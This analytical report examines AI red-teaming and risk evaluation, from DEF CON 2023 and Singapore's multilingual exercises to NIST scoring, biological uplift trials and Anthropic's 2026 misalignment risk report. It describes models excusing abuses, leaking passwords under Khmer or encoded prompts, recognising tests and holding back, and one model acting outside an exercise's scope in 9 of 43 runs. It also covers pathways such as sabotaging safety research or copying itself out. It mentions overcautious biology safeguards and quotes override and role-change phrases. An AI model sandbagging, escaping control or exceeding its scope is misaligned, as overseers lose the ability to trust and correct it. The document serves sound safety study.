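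Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and judges accepted or rejected it. Accepted submissions earned points, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, there were seven judges, and one of the winners entered five times. If the judges shared the work equally, each had about 900 submissions to read.

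### What the participants found

The participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them. The judges accepted 2,702, which is 42% of the submissions and 15.5% of all conversations. (The organisers' slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts, perhaps because the judges never graded some submissions.)

ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*, republished from the Washington Post, gives acceptance rates for individual challenges. The table lists some of these rates alongside the number of conversations.

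| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented geography | 1,069 | 61% |
| False statements about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Inconsistent answers from overprotecting a minority | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Judges also accepted more than half of the submissions in which participants claimed to have extracted the credit card number or gained administrator rights on a fictitious company's network. In one harmless success, Jacob Kuchinsky, aged 11, got a model to give detailed directions to a nonexistent volcano.

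Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that a well-known trick, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, failed all 580 times participants tried it. Prompts that began "You are a", which usually assign the model a role, worked in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts. Starting from a false premise was more effective. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, and the chatbot described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a major producer.

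Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. This may be the exercise's most useful finding, because users who aren't attacking the system often ask questions based on false premises.

### Why the success rates are not risk estimates

People submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the 76% for arithmetic measures how often the judges agreed with them, not how often the models got sums wrong. Suppose that people hold 100 conversations on each of two tasks. On the first they submit 10 and the judges accept 8; on the second they submit 60 and the judges accept 24. The acceptance rate is 80% for the first task and 40% for the second, yet the second produced three times as many failures. The 20% for human rights violations could mean that the models rarely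 excused abuses, or that participants and judges disagreed about what counts as excusing them.

Dividing by all conversations avoids this problem, but the resulting 15.5% depends on which challenges people chose. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number and only 191 about overprotecting minorities. They also had less than an hour and were competing on a leaderboard, which favours challenges that look quick. If they had chosen other challenges, the overall rate would probably have been different even with the same models.

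The rate also combines results from eight models with unequal safeguards. If people used all eight equally, an average of 15.5% could mean that every model failed about that often, or that one failed every time and the other seven each failed in about 3.4% of conversations. Anyone deciding which model to buy would need the rate for each one.

The challenges also limited what could count as a failure. Carlos Moreno, who leads a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a prominent figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans but left out his role in passing racist Jim Crow laws. Moreno worried that students would learn history this way. But the political misinformation challenge asked for false information, and an answer can mislead by omission without saying anything false. None of the 21 challenges tested for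 dangerous biological knowledge, which developers leave to specialist red teams.

As with any red team, the attempts were not a sample of ordinary use. Some of the failures needed no attacker, though, and could happen to any user, as when one participant asked for Florida's GDP in the year 2500 and got an invented figure. According to the organisers' report, quoted by Axios, an attack is hard to distinguish from acceptable use.

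Even with a perfect sample, someone would have to decide what counts as harm. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the seven judges could not agree on whether this was a failure. Some thought it was not, because it described the profession's value to society. Chowdhury, who was also judging, thought it was, because "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly". A company grading millions of conversations would face the same kind of disagreement, and hiring more graders will not give it a neutral answer.

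### What happened to the results

Mislove wrote shortly after the event that the organisers would give the companies the data so they could improve their models. The companies told reporters they would use the data to make their systems safer, according to an NPR story carried by KQED. The public has little way to check whether they did. The conversations do not carry the developers' names, according to parts of the organisers' final report reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). An outsider who finds a failure in the data therefore cannot tell whose model produced it or whether a later version still fails.

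The anonymity was one of the concessions made to get the companies to take part. Before the results came out, the organisers already expected to be barred from comparing the firms' models. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told CyberScoop, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like." Two of the report's five authors came from outside the organising groups, from Google and Cohere, which both had models in the test. The report describes its analysis as independent, but its authors showed it to the corporate, government and civil society partners before publication.

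The organisers released the conversations to researchers, and Humane Intelligence reused them for its 2024 bounty. The organisers also suggested that vendors could use the dataset as a benchmark, for example to compare how often models refuse. Every model would then face the same prompts, but a company could also train on them, and a good score would then be weak evidence that its model can resist new attacks.

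### Would another red team find the same things?

A red-teaming exercise is hard to use as evidence if a second team would have reported different findings. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared DEF CON with five exercises by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The teams differed in ways that probably affected their findings. Crowds with limited time chose risks where they could succeed easily, and might leave more complex ones untested. Subject experts usually had fewer limits on their time, prioritised different risks and explored them in more detail. Some companies tested in one round, while others used the first round to choose targets for the next. Instructions ranged from a specific threat, such as risks to national security, to a general request for harmful behaviour. Vague instructions were meant to produce variety, but some testers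 kept returning to the same easy target.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. This was a fair criticism of how officials and companies talked about red teaming in early 2024. It was weaker as evidence about repeatability, because they worked from public documents and did not run the same test with two teams. Companies had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases.

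Later exercises have shown that results can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Testers in Singapore in 2026 found that identical prompts sometimes extracted protected data and sometimes did not. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt has a probability *p* of succeeding on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

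1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 2%, a team that tries the prompt once will almost certainly report that the model resisted it. A team that tries the same prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of breaking the model, and with 200 tries the chance is 98%. If a team reports only that an attack "worked", readers can't tell how many tries they might need to repeat it.

AI Village dealt with part of this problem in its next exercise, in August 2024. This time 495 people tested a single model, OLMo, and filed 200 reports, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). Entrants now had to show that unwanted outputs were statistically likely rather than one-off, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided whether each report justified a change to the model's documentation, and paid for those that did. Each accepted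 report therefore had a definite consequence, which the 2023 exercise lacked. The judges could also compare the model's behaviour with its documentation, though there was still no standard definition of a flaw.

Graders can also limit what a red team looks for. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner of the 2024 exercise recalls that the organisers accepted only English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. That probably made the grades more consistent, but it excluded failures that occur in other languages. In 2023, Andreas Haupt, a German-speaking doctoral student who finished in the top ten, had found that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English.

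Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events, including DEF CON in 2023. Their interviewees disagreed about what "red-teaming" covers. One cybersecurity specialist said that people in security resent the term's use for work on fairness and ethics. Another practitioner said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Singh and colleagues point out that the public can only test finished systems and has no say in what companies build. They value such events partly for teaching people how models fail. One of the two organisations behind the study helped to host the DEF CON exercise, so the study's criticisms come partly from an insider, and its favourable view of the educational benefits deserves some caution.

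The AI Democracy Projects, which Singh and colleagues describe, used a design better suited to comparison. They gave election officials and other experts five models' answers to the same prompt and asked them to rate each answer for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. A completeness rating could have captured the omission that troubled Moreno. However, testers who all use the same prompt cannot follow up an odd answer with a better question.

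Fixed prompts also lose value as developers learn to block them. NIST concluded from a later competition that such contests help evaluators study what dedicated attackers can find, particularly against models that resist known fixed attacks. The contests have also grown much larger. Gray Swan (2025), which runs them online, reported 1.8 million attempts in a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, of which 62,000 succeeded against 22 models. The lower success rate, 3.4% compared with DEF CON's 15.5%, doesn't show that models had become safer, because Gray Swan counted attempts while DEF CON counted conversations, and Gray Swan's participants were trying to make AI agents carry out 44 specific harmful behaviours.

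### Singapore's multilingual exercises

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, held its first red-teaming exercise in November 2024 to fill the gap in languages. Humane Intelligence helped to organise it. Participants looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), IMDA held the exercise because most red teaming had focused on the West.

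The second exercise, in January 2026, was by invitation. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 specialists took part, including linguists and sociologists as well as security experts. They came from institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries and had three hours to attack seven simulated AI applications in English and the same seven in a language of their own country. Each application held a hidden string of text, called a flag, and testers scored by getting the application to reveal it.

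Flags remove disputes over grading, because the tester either has the right string or doesn't, but they also narrow the search to leaked data. IMDA could not have used them for its 2024 question, because finding a hidden string doesn't show whether an answer is an offensive stereotype.

IMDA divided the attacks into four types and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
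|---|---|---|
| Wording that hides the tester's intent | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual characters or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to politeness, authority or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The largest difference was for unusual characters and encodings, which worked more than twice as often in regional languages. Appeals to politeness and authority worked less often in regional languages, and for the last type there was almost no difference. IMDA concludes that training a model to be safe in English does not protect its users in other languages. The table supports this for some kinds of attack, but factors other than language may have affected the results. The seven challenges were the same in both halves, so solving one in the first language could help a tester solve it in the second. Each country also used one of two underlying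 models, which could explain some of the differences between languages.

IMDA's example from Cambodia has a similar weakness. A tester asked in English for hints about the application's "beloved expression", and it refused to reveal its password, SUNFLOWER. When the tester claimed in Khmer to be learning the language and asked for the word that solved the level, the application revealed it. IMDA points out that the Khmer request was also more subtle. A better test would have used exact translations of both prompts and tried each many times.

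IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that one attack in English took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while in Khmer it succeeded with the first question, whether the application knew any special words. This is a single comparison, but a developer planning to release a product in Cambodia would have good reason to investigate before launch.

### NIST's attempt to make results comparable

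NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines three kinds of test on the same application. Model testing checks how the system responds to set queries, red teamers try to make it fail, and field testing has people use it in realistic conditions. The field tests show how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it, which the DEF CON exercise did not.

According to NIST's slides for prospective participants, a developer connects its application to NIST's platform through a standard interface, so that testers can use different products in the same way. After each session the tester answers a questionnaire. Separate annotators then read the logs and answer questions of their own. The results go into CoRIx, an instrument meant to measure "contextual robustness", or how well a system keeps working across real settings and users' expectations.

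CoRIx produces a tree instead of a single score. The top level summarises the whole assessment, the branches below it cover qualities such as safety and fairness, and the lower levels contain the three kinds of test and then the individual answers. A summary at any level can be a number, a chart or text. A reader who doubts the fairness score can follow it down the tree to see whether it came from users or annotators, and whether they disagreed.

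The slides work through an example with invented figures. Three users in a field test answer one question with 2, 4 and 3 out of 4, and another with 0, 0 and 1. The medians are 3 and 0, which become 0.75 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.375. The annotators' combined answers to three other questions average 0.533. The field test then scores

(0.375 + 0.533) / 2 = 0.454

In the same example, the red team's result is 0.838. NIST uses the higher of the two results as the fairness score, so the score is 0.838; an average would have given 0.646. This is a sensible choice if a higher score means more risk, as the label "risk dimension" on the slides implies, because a serious failure found by the red team still exists even if ordinary users had a good experience.

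The tree makes such choices visible, but people still have to make them. Giving the second annotator question no weight would raise the annotators' average from 0.533 to 0.75 without anyone changing an answer. The questionnaire ratings are also ordinal, so averaging them assumes equal steps between ratings, just as adding up Canada's points does.

Taking the maximum also makes the score depend on the red team's skill, because a better team will find worse failures and raise the score. Two products are therefore comparable only if equally capable teams spent similar effort on each, which a common interface and questionnaire cannot guarantee. NIST could estimate the size of this effect by having two separate red teams test the same application and comparing the scores.

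## Expert red teams and trials on biological misuse

AI companies rely on specialists to judge whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, because there are no past attacks of this kind to count and a full test would mean making a weapon. Companies began by asking experts to assess a model's answers, and later added controlled trials. Biology became the usual subject for this work, and Anthropic points out that every safety framework from a leading AI lab refers to biological risk.

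The quantity of interest is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would have anyway. A model that recites a textbook may sound alarming but provide no uplift, because the attacker could read the textbook instead.

### How a specialist red team works

OpenAI has used outside experts to red-team its models since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company starts from threat models, which set out who might cause harm, to whom and how, and then chooses testers to match. For GPT-4 it prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, while for the image generator DALL·E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

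The company also has to decide which version of the model to give the testers. An early version without safeguards can show what the model can do, but it is harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate it. A nearly finished version shows whether the safeguards work, but if they block an answer, the testers don't know whether the model could have given one. For a severe risk, a company needs both tests, since safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model.

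Some testers get open-ended instructions and others get a list of topics. They record the conversation, the type of problem and a risk rating (often low, medium or high), with their reasons. OpenAI staff then decide whether the output breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. They also turn some findings into automated tests they can repeat on later models. For example, when red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI built a test for unauthorised voices.

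Judging whether an answer would help a real attacker is much harder. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning a model. They used a private interface without the public product's monitoring. Before testing, the experts and the company worked out which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to pose a threat.

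Accuracy matters because an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it will get all 20 right only about 12% of the time. An attacker who can recognise a mistake and ask again will do much better, so the danger also depends on the attacker's skill.

The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas. Anthropic concluded that the model's advantage over the internet was probably small but growing quickly, and could become a serious risk within two or three years. The company sensibly kept the details secret, since attackers could use a list of dangerous questions that worked, but this meant outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust.

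Experts can tell whether an answer is right, but they are also limited as judges of uplift because they already know which parts matter and what to ask next, and a beginner doesn't. Ahmad and colleagues add that as models improve, people need more knowledge to judge their outputs. Anthropic wanted to measure how much a model speeds people up compared with a search engine, which requires a comparison group.

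### The first trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises RAND's 2024 exercise, one of the first such comparisons. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

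This was a reasonable but small first experiment. If RAND had split the teams about evenly, the average team with a model would have had to outperform over 90% of the teams without one for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The result also applies only to models from the summer of 2023.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. Access to the model improved their accuracy at most mildly over using the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

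Anthropic's trials were smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The indicator is part of a comparison of seven AI companies, and the institute listed no such trial for the other six.

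In early 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given novices some uplift, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Expert red teamers had mixed opinions of the model. For Claude Opus 4, a few months later, the trial and red-team results were consistent. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that participants with the model wrote plans 2.53 times as good as the control group's. The expert red teamers said the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

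The agreement is some reassurance that neither result was a fluke. But with eight to ten people in a group, one unusually able participant can shift the average a lot. A ratio also doesn't show how good the plans were. A rise from 10% to 25% of the available marks gives a ratio of about 2.5, and so does a rise from 30% to 76%, but the second would be far more worrying.

### The decision of May 2025

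Based on this evidence, Anthropic applied stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires these protections when a model reaches a set capability threshold. Anthropic explains that they are also required if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but said in its report on the decision that it "could not rule out the need" for it.

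Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said the specific worry is that a model could help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. He says in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the company is unsure, "we want to bias towards caution".

Anthropic's protections included the Constitutional Classifiers it had tested in its bounties, which screen questions and answers. Anthropic aimed the classifiers at long chains of help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up. The protections also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so copying a file as large as the model would take long enough for somebody to notice.

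Anthropic's rule requires evidence that a model is safe, so an inconclusive trial leads to more protection. If a company instead had to strengthen its safeguards only after a trial showed statistically significant uplift, it would have a reason to keep its trials small, because small trials rarely produce significant results. The weak point of Anthropic's rule is that Anthropic itself decides what counts as "sufficiently far below".

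Caution also has drawbacks, mostly for people with legitimate questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later model that switched to a less capable one when users asked about certain biological topics. In August 2026 the company changed the safeguards so that this happened about 85% less often in its tests, and said users would notice the difference when they asked about symptoms or lab results. It is hard to judge whether the earlier safeguards were too strict because nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

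### A trial in a real laboratory

Carrying out a plan in the laboratory is much harder than writing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

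Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

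Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five people without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because success rates were low, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

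The trial's main problem was its low success rates. The design assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

### What the experts had predicted

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the results came out, how many participants would complete the three core tasks. The group included 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

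| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Expert opinion did not match the trial's results, and the virologists were the least accurate. The median virologist expected 30% of participants to succeed even without AI help, more than four times the actual share, so much of the error was in judging beginners rather than models. People with years of laboratory experience may forget how hard the work is at first. If so, a red teamer who reads a model's correct instructions may also overestimate what a beginner could do with them. With only 17 virologists, the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain.

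During the trial, participants with models came to think the models helped less than they had believed in the second week, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because videos show what to do with your hands. Models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photo of their work for advice.

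### Better results on a screen

Models from the same period helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biological questions and computing exercises. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked either with models or without them throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

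Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to more than 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its level without models, which is still a large effect.

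Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without models 5.1%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. A trial of beginners in 2025 may therefore underestimate what people will achieve once they know how to use the same models. About 90% of participants with models also gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

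The two trials' results are compatible because they tested different work. The on-screen tasks left out manual skill, contamination and experiments that fail for no obvious reason. The laboratory trial included those difficulties, but Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. Real attackers would also have to avoid the police. Because the tasks were easier than an attack, a participant's success would not show that the participant could carry one out.

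Other omissions could make the trial understate the risk. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. It also reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at some tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. A trial in which beginners type questions into a chatbot does not measure what someone could do by giving the work to an agent.

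### Larger trials and a different baseline

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published a much larger planning study in July 2026. In it, 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology, played an attacker in an invented scenario. Some wrote their plans with an unreleased model, some with ordinary internet search, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Each plan received four to six assessments from technical and security experts who did not know whether the writer had used the model.

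The researchers set their standard for "material uplift" in advance. The improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases, well above the study's 10% threshold for concern. A red team without a control group might have reported a serious risk based on these ratings alone. But the comparison with a control group suggests that people with a search engine could write plans of roughly similar quality.

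The standard for uplift was strict, though. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but didn't help them improve one would not meet it, and Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one field the two effects went in opposite directions. A strict standard prevents false alarms but misses some real effects, and Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2025. The experts also judged the plans only on paper, and Gupta and colleagues accept that no one should ever carry them out.

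In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training data to counter the problem and updated its content filter. The model was below the thresholds in a second round of tests.

Some companies now compare their model with another company's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used a pre-release version of the Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. The report states that the result is not statistically significant. Because nearly everyone scored zero, the test was too hard to reveal differences between the models, but the scores suggest that neither model made the task easy for these 20 people.

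Comparing a new model with a rival is a reasonable way to measure how much a particular release adds to the danger, but it can mislead if every company does it. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chances by 10% over the last one. Each developer could report a small increase, yet after ten releases the chances would be about 2.6 times what they were. A control group without any AI would reveal that growth.

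### When models outgrow the tests

For a while, companies could rule out danger more easily by testing a model's biological knowledge, because a model that did worse than experts probably couldn't replace one. That argument failed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The laboratory trial showed that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, so once models had saturated these tests, the scores were little help in judging the risk.

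Trials can fill part of the gap, but slowly. The evaluation group METR (2026) published the reflections of a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests run in between.

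This works only if a company can correct its mistakes. If a later trial turns out badly, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The researcher also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good ones take months to develop.

Anthropic has moved towards overall judgement. It revised its policy in February 2026, and *Section 2*, an outside summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the new version puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on a general assessment of risk. Mythos Preview had saturated many of the concrete tests. The company now uses two broad categories:

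- CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.
- CB-2 means that it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reaches the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and blocks dangerous biological work, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1.

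The 2025 decision was about whether a model might help a novice. Anthropic now assumes that its best models can, and asks the harder question of whether they can replace an expert. Its newer tests include designing RNA sequences and predicting how changes to a virus's outer shell affect its function, alongside evaluations that people run. These design problems are harder to saturate than questions with known answers, but they are still proxies, because success at one of them doesn't show that a model could guide a whole weapons programme.

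MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the September decision, discusses how much the decision depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. This work is hard to avoid. A trial of CB-2 would need teams of experts, who are harder to recruit than novices, and METR's researcher notes that success is harder to define for novel research than for established procedures.

### What finding nothing proves

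If testers run 3,000 independent trials, drawn at random from real use, and see no dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That limit would allow up to about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. That many rude answers might be acceptable, but even one answer that helps someone with a weapon that could kill thousands might be too many.

Red-team results do not support even this limit, because the attempts are not independent. An expert who thinks of one approach may try hundreds of versions of it, and if the model resists one version it will probably resist the others. Suppose ten experts make 300 attempts each. If all of one expert's attempts succeed or fail together, there are really only ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26%. For cases in between, statisticians use an approximate correction, where *n* is the number of attempts, *m* the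 number per expert and *r* the correlation between attempts by the same expert:

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

In practice nobody knows the correlation, but if it were only 0.1, the 3,000 attempts would give as much information as about 97 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 3%.

The attempts also aren't a representative sample of real use. Experts try much harder than ordinary users to cause harm, so their failure is good evidence that ordinary users won't cause it by accident. The main concern, though, is deliberate attackers, who can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working and ten attackers make 500 attempts each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 99%. The successful attacker can then reuse the method or share it.

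Time limits matter for a similar reason. A weakness might take a skilled tester 1,000 hours to find on average, with the same chance of discovery in every hour. A red team that works for 150 hours, about as long as Anthropic's in 2023, would then have a 14% chance of finding it. About six out of seven such teams would miss it, even if they all did their work well.

Red teams can also miss problems because of which version of a model they are given. If testers see only the version with safeguards, they may wrongly conclude from a refusal that the model lacks the knowledge. If they see an early version, the company may later release a more capable one. Ahmad and colleagues warn that companies often update models after release as well, so a red team's findings can go out of date.

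Trials with a comparison group avoid some of these problems, but they can miss rare successes. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could complete a dangerous project without AI, and five in 1,000 could do it with AI. With millions of users, that fivefold increase could matter enormously. Yet in a trial the size of the one in Cambridge, there would be about a 63% chance that nobody in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

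More hours and participants would reduce these errors, but they would not help if a model holds back when it recognises a test. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, warned that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

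## Anthropic's 2026 claim of low catastrophic risk and METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its own models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One example is a model that underperforms on purpose when it recognises a test. METR reviewed Anthropic's judgement in October and agreed that the risk was probably low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence could rule out misalignment with any confidence.

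### The company's reports

In a risk report, an AI company says how dangerous it thinks its models are at a given date, and why. Anthropic published a pilot version in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which until then had mostly dealt with people misusing models. They judged that there was a very low, though "not fully negligible", risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe.

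Anthropic now issues a report every three to six months, and the August edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly better overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2.

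The section on misalignment covers models that work inside powerful organisations and could tamper with their systems or decisions. Anthropic considers eight pathways to disaster. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could plant code or training data that helps a later misaligned model. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine other AI developers or major governments.

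Nobody can measure how often such failures lead to catastrophe, because as far as anyone knows none ever has. The harm could also be indirect. If a model skewed the results of safety research, the damage might come years later through a different model, and investigators might never trace it back. Researchers have measured how often some smaller failures occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. This rate can't be converted into a rate of catastrophe, because nobody knows what fraction of such failures would grow into a disaster.

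### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic defines the risk as an expected harm and then splits it up by kind of misalignment. For each kind, the risk is roughly

chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × chance that nobody stops it

The company fills in these terms with words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would somebody stop a catastrophe? |
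|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Counted under expected harm | Low | Likely |

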